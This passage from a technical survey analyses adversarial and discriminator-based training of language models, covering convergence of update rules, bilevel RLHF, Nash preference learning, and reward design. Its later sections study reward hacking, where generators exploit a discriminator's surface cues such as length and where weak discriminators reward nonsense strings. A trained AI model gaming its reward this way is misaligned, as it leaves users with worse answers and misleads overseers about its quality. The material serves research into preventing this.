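Joint training usually uses alternating updates, in which the generator updates first and the discriminator's update then uses the new $x$. This gives $y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1} = \eta x_t + (1-\eta^2)y_t$.

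Extragradient takes a trial step for both players, measures the gradients at the trial point, and applies them from the original position. The trial point is $(x_t - \eta y_t,\; y_t + \eta x_t)$, so the real step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(y_t + \eta x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(x_t - \eta y_t)$$

Each rule multiplies the position $(x,y)$ by a fixed matrix:

$$M_{\mathrm{sim}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\eta \\ \eta & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_{\mathrm{alt}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\eta \\ \eta & 1-\eta^2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_{\mathrm{extra}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\eta^2 & -\eta \\ \eta & 1-\eta^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

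A simultaneous step is always at right angles to the line from the solution to the current point, so it lands slightly farther from the solution. Each step multiplies the squared distance by $1+\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance after 100 steps is $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ times its starting value. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

The alternating matrix has determinant 1 and, for any $\eta$ below 2, two complex eigenvalues of size 1, so the motion neither grows nor shrinks. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ stays constant, so the pair moves along an ellipse, staying between 0.98 and 1.03 from the solution. One lap takes about 63 steps.

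Extragradient multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta^2)^2 + \eta^2 = 0.9901$ at each step, so the distance is about 0.61 after 100 steps. The trial step helps because it evaluates each gradient at an estimate of the opponent's next position.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) proved these three behaviours in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* and extended the results to bilinear games with many variables. They stress that the oscillation happens even with exact gradients, so random noise isn't the cause.

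Extragradient needs two gradient computations per update, and with language models, the gradient at the trial point would also need a fresh batch of responses from the trial generator. Gidel and colleagues halved the number of gradient computations by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point. In their image experiments, averaging and extrapolation improved two standard quality measures by 4% to 6%.

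*Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) gives a simple game on which extragradient converges with exact gradients but diverges geometrically when the gradients are estimated from samples. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* proposes a long trial step followed by a shorter real one, which converges with probability 1 on a class of problems that includes this game.

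### Damping and its price

Damping adds a cost for moving away from a chosen point. In language-model training, the KL penalty damps the generator, and weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights, can damp the discriminator. In the two-number game, quadratic penalties of weight $\mu$ do the same job:

$$\min_x \max_y\; xy + \frac{\mu}{2}x^2 - \frac{\mu}{2}y^2$$

The gradients become $y + \mu x$ for the generator and $x - \mu y$ for the discriminator, so simultaneous updates have the matrix

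$$M_{\mathrm{damped}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\eta\mu & -\eta \\ \eta & 1-\eta\mu \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared distance now changes by a factor of $(1-\eta\mu)^2 + \eta^2$ per step. Expanding the square gives $1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2\mu^2 + \eta^2$, which is below 1 exactly when

$$2\mu > \eta\,(1+\mu^2)$$

With a step of 0.1, the penalty has to exceed about 0.05 to stop the spiral from growing. A weaker penalty only slows the growth, and a larger step needs a larger penalty.

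If $\mu = \eta$, this matrix is the same as extragradient's, so in this game the trial step works like a penalty whose weight is the step size. The table shows the distance from the solution after 100 steps of size 0.1, starting from $(1,0)$.

| Update rule | No penalty | Penalties of weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.22 |

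Alternating updates gain more from damping than simultaneous ones do, and the advantage grows in harder games. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analyses games in which both sides have some damping. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the steepest curvature or coupling in the game to the weakest damping, which is 10 in the example here. Near the solution, simultaneous updates need a number of steps proportional to $\kappa^2$, while alternating updates need a number proportional to $\kappa$, the same order as extragradient. In the paper's GAN experiments, alternating updates did about as well as optimistic updates, a variant of extragradient that reuses past gradients to save computation. These results are a fair defence of the plain alternation commonly used in joint training, provided that both sides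 have damping.

Damping is free only if its anchor is the right answer, and a KL penalty pulls towards a reference model that probably doesn't write replies of the right length. Suppose that the reference model's replies are too long by $c$. The generator's penalty is then $\frac{\mu}{2}(x-c)^2$, and setting both gradients to zero gives

$$x = \frac{\mu^2 c}{1+\mu^2}, \qquad y = \frac{\mu c}{1+\mu^2}$$

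With $c=1$ and $\mu=0.1$, the replies end up only 0.01 too long, because the discriminator keeps some weight on length, which counteracts the pull toward longer replies. With $\mu=1$ they end up 0.5 too long.

Anchoring the discriminator to the wrong weight does more harm. If its penalty pulls $y$ towards a weight $d$ learned early in training, when long replies were a good sign that the generator had written them, the game settles at $x = -\mu d/(1+\mu^2)$. For $d=1$ and $\mu=0.1$, the replies are too short by about 0.1, which is about ten times the error from the generator's anchor. Extragradient avoids this error because its trial step has no effect where both gradients are already zero.

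### Letting one side learn faster

Another way to stop the cycle is to let the discriminator finish learning before the generator moves. Suppose that only the discriminator has a penalty. For a fixed $x$, it maximises $xy - \frac{\mu}{2}y^2$, and the best choice is $y^* = x/\mu$. Substituting this back leaves the generator with

$$\min_x\; \frac{x^2}{2\mu}$$

The generator now has an ordinary minimisation problem, with its minimum where it matches its target, because the function it descends includes the opponent's reaction.

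That function can be too steep for the generator's step size. Its curvature is $1/\mu$, so a generator step of size $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta/\mu$, and the run converges only if $\eta < 2\mu$. With $\eta=0.1$, the generator reaches the match in one step if $\mu=0.1$, but if $\mu=0.01$, each step multiplies $x$ by −9 and the run diverges. A discriminator with no penalty has no finite best response, because any mismatch lets it keep improving its objective by increasing the magnitude of its weight on length.

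Training a discriminator to completion before every generator step is expensive, so a cheaper approach gives the two sides different learning rates and updates them together. Take simultaneous updates with a generator step $\alpha$, a discriminator step $\beta$ and the same discriminator penalty:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\alpha \\ \beta & 1-\beta\mu \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is $1 - \beta\mu + \alpha\beta$. As long as $\beta$ is not very large, the pair converges exactly when the determinant is below 1, which means $\alpha < \mu$. Within that range, the discriminator's learning rate $\beta$ doesn't affect whether the pair converges, but it does affect whether the pair oscillates on the way to the solution. The oscillation disappears only when $\beta/\alpha > 4/\mu^2$. With a penalty of 1, the discriminator must learn more than 4 times as fast as the generator, and with a penalty of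 0.1, more than 400 times as fast. With no penalty, the determinant exceeds 1 at every pair of learning rates and the spiral grows, so different learning rates can help only when the penalty already provides damping.

*A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization* (Hong, Wai and colleagues, 2022) studies the general problem of an inner learner adapting to an outer one. Both learners update at every step from noisy gradients, and the outer learner's step size shrinks faster, so the inner learner stays close to its best response. When both problems curve upwards everywhere (strong convexity), the squared error after $K$ steps is of order $K^{-2/3}$. If the outer problem is only weakly convex, meaning it can bend downwards in places, the rate falls to $K^{-2/5}$. The inner problem must be strongly convex in every case, for the same reason that the discriminator in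 the two-number game needs its penalty.

### RLHF as a leader and a follower

The most developed theory of jointly training a generator and a reward model casts them as a leader and a follower. In Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, the leader chooses a reward and the follower responds with the policy that is optimal for it. For RLHF with a KL penalty, this reads

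$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim \pi^*_\phi}\big[\mathcal{L}(\phi;\, y_1,y_2)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \pi^*_\phi = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is a preference loss such as Bradley-Terry. The two sides are not direct opponents as they are in a GAN, because the reward model's aim is to predict people's choices. But they still interact. Changing $\phi$ changes the loss directly, through the scores, and indirectly, through the responses that the generator learns to write:

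$$\nabla\Phi(\phi) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \phi} + \Big(\frac{d\pi^*_\phi}{d\phi}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \pi}$$

where $f$ is the expected loss and $\Phi(\phi)$ is its value once the generator has adapted. Ordinary online RLHF uses the direct term alone. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, blame this omission for the drift between the responses that the reward model learns from and the ones that it later has to score.

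The indirect term is hard to compute because its exact formula involves second derivatives of the generator's objective. Penalty methods avoid these by using two copies of the generator. One copy is trained on the reward alone, and the other is also trained to lower the leader's loss, with a small weight $c$. The difference between the two copies' gradients with respect to the reward, divided by $c$, approximates the indirect term.

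Suppose a reward model puts weight $w$ on a feature, and the generator uses the feature by an amount $a$ with a penalty of $a^2/2$, so its best response is $a=w$. The reward model's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$. At $w=2$ the generator overshoots, and the true slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is 1. An alternating update holds $a$ fixed, so it leaves $w$ unchanged because the loss doesn't contain $w$ directly. The slope can instead be estimated by training a second copy of the generator with $c$ times the reward model's loss added to its own. With $c=0.1$, the second copy settles at $a = 2.1/1.1 \approx 1.91$, and the estimate is $(2-1.91)/0.1 \approx 0.91$. Shrinking $c$ brings the estimate closer to 1 but also magnifies sampling noise. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) controls that noise by evaluating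 both copies on the same sampled trajectories.

Proofs that such methods converge usually rely on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For an objective $J$ to maximise, with best value $J^*$, it requires that

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2m\,\big(J^* - J(\theta)\big)$$

for some $m>0$. The gradient can then vanish only at the best value, so training can't stall on a poor plateau. This is weaker than strong convexity, but Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, note that reinforcement learning with the usual policies generally satisfies neither. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal constructed a smooth policy with exactly representable values that still has a poor stationary point.

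The generator's best response may also jump. If two styles of reply earn nearly equal rewards, a change in their difference from −0.01 to +0.01 switches the optimal policy from always using one style to always using the other. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) handles jumps and ties, in problems that also impose safety or resource limits, by differentiating the average outcome of a randomised training run. A KL penalty smooths the jump. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that uses both styles equally, the same change in reward moves one style's share only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

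Smoothing has the same price as damping, since the run then solves a slightly different problem. Zeng and colleagues fade out an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy varied, so that the run approaches the original problem. In their experiments, which included training a small language model to write happy tweets, keeping the bonus fixed generally gave worse solutions to the original problem. But fading it out makes their guarantee far more expensive:

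| Guarantee | Main condition on the generator | Samples needed for error $\varepsilon$ | Extra samples to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy bonus | Finite states and actions | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times |
| Zeng and colleagues, fading bonus | Finite states and actions | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Gaur, Bedi and colleagues | Neural policy, weak form of the PL condition | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | 11 times |
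| Saxena and Aggarwal | Constrained problem, approximate best response | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | 256 times |
| Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal | Strong KL penalty, policy stays near its start | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |

The table is only a rough guide because the rates omit logarithmic factors and the papers do not all measure error in the same way. The guarantee in the last row, which looks the best, covers only a limited region around the initial policy. If the generator leaves that region, the algorithm stops and returns its starting reward.

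For KL-regularised RLHF there is also a shortcut that removes one of the players. The best response has a closed form, $\pi^*_r(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between them. The generator's probabilities can therefore replace the reward model, which reduces the two-level problem to a single level. SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment) is based on this reduction, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it from pairs to ranked lists.

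Removing the second player ends the rotation but doesn't make the remaining problem easy. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) guarantees good curvature for SAIL only while $\beta$ times the distance of the weights from their starting point stays below about 0.174. For $\beta=1$, the odds between two responses can then change by a factor of at most about 1.4, so the guarantee covers very little training. An extra KL penalty restores good curvature over a larger bounded region, and the number of samples needed then grows only slightly faster than $1/\varepsilon$.

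### When preferences have no single winner

The updates cause the cycle in the two-number game, but people's preferences can also contain a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank responses A, B and C. From best to worst, the first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Suppose raters prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. No Bradley-Terry reward model can represent these preferences, because it gives each response a single score and A would have to score higher than itself. If the reward model keeps retraining on comparisons with whatever the generator currently writes, the response it scores highest keeps changing. A generator that mostly writes A shifts to C, which beats A, then to B, which beats C, and then back to A, which beats B. Slower learning makes each cycle longer, but there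 is still no response that beats the other two.

Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed a different goal in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They treat alignment as a game between two policies, each trying to write responses that people prefer to the other's. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither side can improve on alone. In the example, it is the policy that writes A, B and C equally often, which no rival beats more than half the time. The version with a KL penalty, as in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), a paper about diffusion models, is

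$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_1,\,y'\sim\pi_2}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_1$ maximises $J$, $\pi_2$ minimises it, and $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that people prefer $y$. The penalties damp both sides, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the game then has exactly one equilibrium, with the same policy on both sides. A developer can therefore train a single model against itself.

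A game can have an equilibrium without training converging to it, and much of the later work concerns which policy a convergence guarantee covers. In the two-number game, alternating updates are still 1.02 from the solution after 100 steps, but the average of the positions along the way is only 0.19 from it, because opposite sides of the loop cancel. Average-iterate results cover only that average, which isn't much use for language models because, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out, a developer would have to store and run every past model. The useful property is last-iterate convergence, which means that the final model itself approaches the equilibrium.

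Nash-MD, the algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, has last-iterate convergence for tabular policies, which keep a separate probability for every response. It trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the initial policy, a less extreme opponent than the current policy alone. A variant trains against a moving average of past weights, which approximates using all the old models without storing them. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) and EGPO also aim at last-iterate convergence, and EGPO uses the trial step described above.

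Two later results relax the assumptions. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies parametrised policies instead of tabular ones. It establishes last-iterate convergence for plain self-play, but its analysis also suggests a stability limit, so it adds a proximal-point scheme that penalises moving far from a recent policy. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) drops the KL penalty. Its optimistic updates converge at a geometric rate after an initial phase, provided that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. That condition seems doubtful for language, where a reply that loses to all the others should have probability zero at equilibrium.

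*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that INPO, one of these self-play methods, is equivalent to repeated adversarial imitation with the preference source as the expert. Some stability theory may therefore carry over between the preference game and discriminator training, although the proof covers what the updates compute, not whether they converge.

### Assumptions that language-model training breaks

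The clearest mismatch between theory and practice is the assumption of a tabular policy, meaning that the model can set each response's probability independently. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues point out that SAIL and several related methods rely on this assumption for their closed-form solutions. A neural network shares weights across all responses, so it may be unable to reach the closed-form solution, and shortening replies to one prompt can change replies to others.

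Wu, Liu and colleagues assume that training updates only the last layer, on fixed features, and that every direction in weight space changes the output probabilities by at least some minimum amount. The first assumption describes a real but unusual way of fine-tuning, and they tested their method both that way and with a more common one. The second is implausible for a full network with billions of partly redundant weights.

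The timescale results apply only if the fast learner stays near its best response. Generative adversarial distillation trains the discriminator for one round on each batch of replies. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the generator changes, and it can't be determined from the learning rates because the two models have different losses and gradient scales.

GRPO violates another assumption, that each player's update shrinks as the game nears its solution. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, the generator's update stays the same size even when the discriminator's weight on length is small. In the two-number game, $x$ would then move by a fixed amount at every step and could keep oscillating around the match without settling there. Damping the discriminator's weight towards zero would no longer weaken the generator's update, though it would still change when the update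 reverses direction. A falling learning rate would shrink the remaining oscillation.

These conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so a run that violates them may still converge. Plain alternation works well enough to remain the standard way to train GANs, and generative adversarial distillation stayed stable in practice. But when the conditions are violated, the theorems don't guarantee that a particular run will converge. A run that looks stable for its first few hundred steps may be partway through a slow cycle.

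## How the discriminator's score becomes a reward, and how that signal fails

In the two-number game, the discriminator was just one weight on one feature. A real discriminator outputs a probability, and the developer has to choose how to turn it into a reward. That choice determines which difference from the reference responses the generator learns to reduce and how noisy its updates are.

### What the best discriminator measures

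For a given prompt, let $\rho(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ among the reference responses and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the generator. (Here $\rho$ describes the reference responses, not the reference model in the KL penalty.) With cross-entropy training, each response contributes the following to the discriminator's objective:

$$\rho(y)\log D(y) + \pi(y)\log\big(1-D(y)\big)$$

The derivative with respect to $D$ is $\rho/D - \pi/(1-D)$, which is zero when $\rho(1-D) = \pi D$. The result is the same best discriminator as in a GAN:

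$$D^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)}$$

The discriminator's score for a response depends only on the ratio $\rho/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the response's probability among the references and $\pi$ is its probability under the generator. A score of 0.9 means that the response is nine times as common among the references as in the generator's output. The score doesn't measure quality directly, so an excellent response scores low if the generator writes it much more often than it appears among the references.

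Suppose replies are either bulleted lists or plain paragraphs. The references use each half the time, and the generator uses lists 90% of the time. The best discriminator scores a list $0.5/1.4 = 0.357$ and a paragraph $0.5/0.6 = 0.833$.

The simplest reward is $D$ itself. If the discriminator is optimal, the generator's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[D^*(y)] = \sum_y \frac{\rho\,\pi}{\rho+\pi} = \frac12 - \frac14\sum_y\frac{(\pi-\rho)^2}{\pi+\rho}$$

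The second step uses $4\rho\pi = (\rho+\pi)^2 - (\rho-\pi)^2$ and the fact that each distribution sums to 1. The last sum is the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the distributions match and 2 when they don't overlap. Raising the average reward lowers this divergence. In the example, the average reward is $0.9 \times 0.357 + 0.1 \times 0.833 = 0.405$, compared with 0.5 for a perfect match.

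A generator update, however, treats the scores as fixed. With scores fixed at 0.357 and 0.833, the best policy is to write only paragraphs, for an average reward of 0.833. Once the discriminator adapts to that policy, a paragraph scores $0.5/1.5 = 0.333$, and the generator's average reward is lower than when it started. The formula describes training well only if the generator moves in small steps and the discriminator keeps up. Even then, differentiating with the scores held fixed gives the slope of a slightly different quantity, the KL divergence from $\rho$ to the equal mixture of $\rho$ and $\pi$. This divergence is also smallest when $\pi$ matches $\rho$, so the target is the same.

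### Other ways to turn the score into a reward

Damani and colleagues compare $D$ with three other functions of the score. The table shows all four for the list-and-paragraph example, along with $\log D$, which they don't include. The $\log D$ row follows from the same kind of calculation.

| Reward | Range | List | Paragraph | Average now | Average at a match | Divergence in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
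| $D$ | 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Vincze-Le Cam |
| Logit, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | Unbounded both ways | −0.59 | 1.61 | −0.37 | 0 | KL from generator to references |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0 to infinity | 0.44 | 1.79 | 0.58 | 0.69 | KL from generator to the equal mixture |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | 0 to infinity | 0.75 | 2.24 | 0.89 | 1 | Squared Hellinger |
| $\log D$ | Minus infinity to 0 | −1.03 | −0.18 | −0.94 | −0.69 | A difference of two KL divergences |

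Every row favours paragraphs, and every average peaks when the generator matches the references. The rewards differ in sign and range.

The sign of the discriminator's reward matters when a verifier multiplies that reward by 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The average reward is then the share of correct answers times their average discriminator reward. With the logit and the mix of correct answers in the table, raising the share of correct answers from 50% to 100% lowers the average reward from −0.18 to −0.37, so the generator earns more by answering wrongly. With $\log D$, every correct answer earns less than the zero for a wrong one. The zero reward that Bou and colleagues give to malformed responses would cause the same problem if the discriminator's rewards were negative. If the discriminator is the only reward and no response gets a special zero, the sign doesn't matter under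 GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* can therefore use $\log D$.

The reward's range affects variance. Suppose the generator writes paragraphs only once in a thousand replies. A paragraph then gets a reward of 0.998 with $D$, about 6.2 with the logit or $-\log(1-D)$, and 22.4 with the square root, so one rare sample can dominate an update. According to Damani and colleagues, the square root gives the generator a stronger incentive than $-\log(1-D)$ to produce the kinds of response it underproduces, but it has higher variance. They chose $D$ because it is positive and bounded, and Bou and colleagues chose it because it was more stable in their experiments.

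A developer can also limit the reward's range by changing the discriminator's training targets. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies on a teacher's recorded behaviour, uses the logit as the reward but trains the discriminator towards 0.9 for the teacher and 0.1 for the student instead of 1 and 0. The optimal discriminator's output then stays between 0.1 and 0.9, so its logit stays between −2.2 and 2.2.

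The logit has an advantage over the others when training includes a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. The best generator is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so a reward of $\beta\log(\rho/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ makes it exactly $\rho$. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) builds on this result for flow-matching models, a family that includes image generators, and estimates the log ratio with a discriminator's logit. In the example with $\beta=1$, the reward multiplies the starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 by 0.56 and 5, giving 0.5 for both.

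In principle, a single discriminator is enough if it is trained against the starting generator and then frozen. If it instead keeps updating against the current generator, its logit shrinks as the generator improves, while the KL penalty keeps pulling the generator back toward its starting point. In the example, training would settle at 75% lists. But the frozen discriminator must estimate ratios accurately for responses that the starting generator almost never writes, and it has little training data on them.

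GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes some of these differences. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, only the sign of their reward difference affects the update. All five rewards therefore produce the same update in that case. In larger groups, the spacing between rewards still matters. If four responses score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.99, the one scoring 0.3 has an advantage of −0.28 with $D$, −0.51 with $-\log(1-D)$ and +0.09 with $\log D$, which spreads low scores apart.

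### When the discriminator wins outright

If the discriminator can identify nearly every generated response, it gives all of them scores close to zero. The rewards in a group might then be 0.001, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.004. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the largest advantage would be 0.002 and the generator would hardly learn. Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, these rewards update the generator as strongly as 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 would.

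This is harmful only if the small differences are mostly noise. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model each reward as a true value plus noise. They point out that the division gives every prompt the same weight, regardless of how much of the spread is real. For example, if the true values in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, nearly all the variance is real. If the standard deviation of the true values falls to 0.001 and the noise stays the same, only a tenth of the variance is real, but the update is just as large.

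Li and colleagues studied reward models that predict quality. Extending their argument to a winning discriminator is a derivation rather than an experimental result. It assumes that the noise does not shrink along with the true differences. If both shrank together, the division would preserve an accurate ranking even though the differences were small.

The discriminator may not rank generated responses accurately. It is trained to separate them from references, whereas GRPO uses only the differences in score between generated responses to the same prompt. Once a single cue identifies all the generated responses, the discriminator's loss is almost zero, so further training does little to improve its ranking of them.

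*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* reports a related result for discriminators that weren't saturated. They scored GPT-5.1's demonstrations above another model's responses in 83% of random pairs for adult users and 91% for children. But when the same discriminators picked the best of 16 responses to a prompt, their choice beat a randomly chosen alternative in only 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The paper suggests the 16 responses may have been too alike for selection to help much.

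Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using GRPO against a fixed reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised Llama's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. Its win rate on the creative-writing prompts in ArenaHard, another benchmark, rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the error ranges just overlap. In mathematics, where a verifier gave rewards of exactly 0 or 1, removing the division made little difference.

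The binary case is safer because the standard deviation can't become very small. With eight responses and at least one right and one wrong, it is always between 0.33 and 0.5. Fractional rewards have no such minimum. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains a recommender system, the reward was the share of sampled responders who named an item. If only one response in a group got a nonzero reward, it could get the same advantage whether one of 40 responders named its item or all 40 did. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally. The paper describes the amplification as a worst case.

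If every response in a group earns the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the group provides no useful advantage, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes. Near-ties are riskier than exact ties because dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies the differences, unless they are smaller than the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator.

Damani and colleagues removed this division, but Bou and colleagues kept it, and their results show how it might help. When a verifier marks every response to a prompt wrong, the generator learns nothing from them, but a discriminator can still rank them. On a chemistry task that the generator found hard at first, far more groups of responses had nonzero advantages with the discriminator than with the verifier. Accuracy also rose faster, and Bou and colleagues suggest the additional nonzero advantages as one possible explanation.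 This explanation requires small differences in the discriminator's scores to be meaningful. Both teams also skip discriminator updates when the discriminator's accuracy gets too high.

### When the discriminator is too weak

A weak discriminator fails differently, by giving the same score to responses that differ in ways it can't detect. Suppose the task is to multiply 1,234 by 5,678 and the discriminator can check only the size of the answer and its last digit. The correct product is 7,006,652, but 7,016,652 gets the same score. The reward doesn't favor the correct answer, so the generator can stop improving while still making errors of this kind.

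A discriminator that can't tell any responses apart outputs 0.5 for all of them. The best discriminator also outputs 0.5 when the generator is perfect, so you can't tell from the average reward whether the discriminator has failed or the generator has succeeded.

Bou and colleagues measured the effect of discriminator size by training the same generator with different discriminators under the same settings. The discriminator was the only source of reward, and they used a verifier just to measure the results. The table shows the share of correct answers on held-out problems. In Countdown-Code, the generator writes an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number.

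| Task | Smaller discriminator | Larger discriminator | Verifier as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 86.1% (0.6 billion parameters) | 94.9% (4 billion) | 93.8% |
| Countdown-Code | 71.8% (1.7 billion) | 87.8% (32 billion) | 85.8% |

On Countdown-Code, the smaller discriminators led to generators that plateaued or got worse. The larger discriminators' scores followed the size of the numerical error more closely, especially late in training. A near miss then gets a higher reward than an answer that is far off, which gives the generator a direction in which to improve.

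The task also determines whether a discriminator is strong enough. In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, training with a discriminator as the only reward led the generator to make small, human-like edits but didn't raise the share of correct fixes. Judging whether a patch works is harder than judging the size of an edit because it requires working out what the program does.

Weak discriminators can also give high scores to text that no person would write. *Limitation Learning* (2025) trained a dialogue model by adversarial imitation and then examined the replies with the highest and lowest learned rewards. The highest-scoring replies were a single word and a question mark, and the lowest-scoring were question marks alone. A few random strings of tokens also scored highly. The discriminator had distinguished human replies from generated ones effectively during training, so its accuracy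 did not reveal these errors.

### When the discriminator relies on surface cues

A discriminator can accurately separate generated text from human text without measuring quality. Length, formatting and overused words are often easier cues than quality, and cross-entropy training reinforces any cue that improves classification. The generator then changes whichever features the discriminator uses.

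Damani and colleagues tested this with story writing. The generator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning on human stories from Reddit. Its reward was the discriminator's score multiplied by the result of a comparison in which another language model chose between the generated story and a human one. The discriminator read the full stories in one version and, in the other, short descriptions of their plot, style and tone written by Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

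The discriminator that read full stories relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between much longer and much shorter during training, the same cycle as in the two-number game. When the discriminator read the descriptions instead, training was more stable and the generator won more comparisons with human stories. Damani and colleagues think this is because the descriptions remove superficial variation, though they made the comparison on only one task.

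Descriptions change the discriminator's input. If $\phi(y)$ is the description of story $y$, the best discriminator compares how often each description occurs among the human and the generated stories, so two stories with the same description get the same score. If the descriptions leave out length, the generator can't raise its score by changing the length, but the discriminator can't correct it either. Similarly, if they leave out a fault such as a repeated paragraph, the discriminator's score gives the generator no incentive to fix it. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which differences matter.

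*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* makes that decision explicitly, with eight named features such as helpfulness, topic and length. In one experiment, a frozen discriminator had learned to give higher scores to longer replies. The generator's average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations it was supposed to imitate averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the demonstration above the generated reply in only 7.6% of random pairs.

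The paper describes two attempted remedies, retraining the discriminator during the run and removing length from the features. The table gives the win rate against the original model, excluding ties, for generators that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

| Features | Frozen discriminator | Updated discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, including length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

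Either remedy avoided most of the loss. The researchers knew to remove the length feature only because they could inspect the discriminator's weights and see that length was responsible, which is much harder when the discriminator is a language model.

Bou and colleagues are more optimistic about surface cues. They argue that the generator soon matches the references on easy features, so a capable discriminator has to move on to deeper ones. The results for the updated discriminator in the length experiment fit this account, since replies settled at about 648 tokens and a demonstration outscored a generated reply in 54% of pairs, close to chance. The story-writing swings don't fit it, because the generator kept overshooting the cue instead of matching it.

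## Training with the discriminator as the only reward

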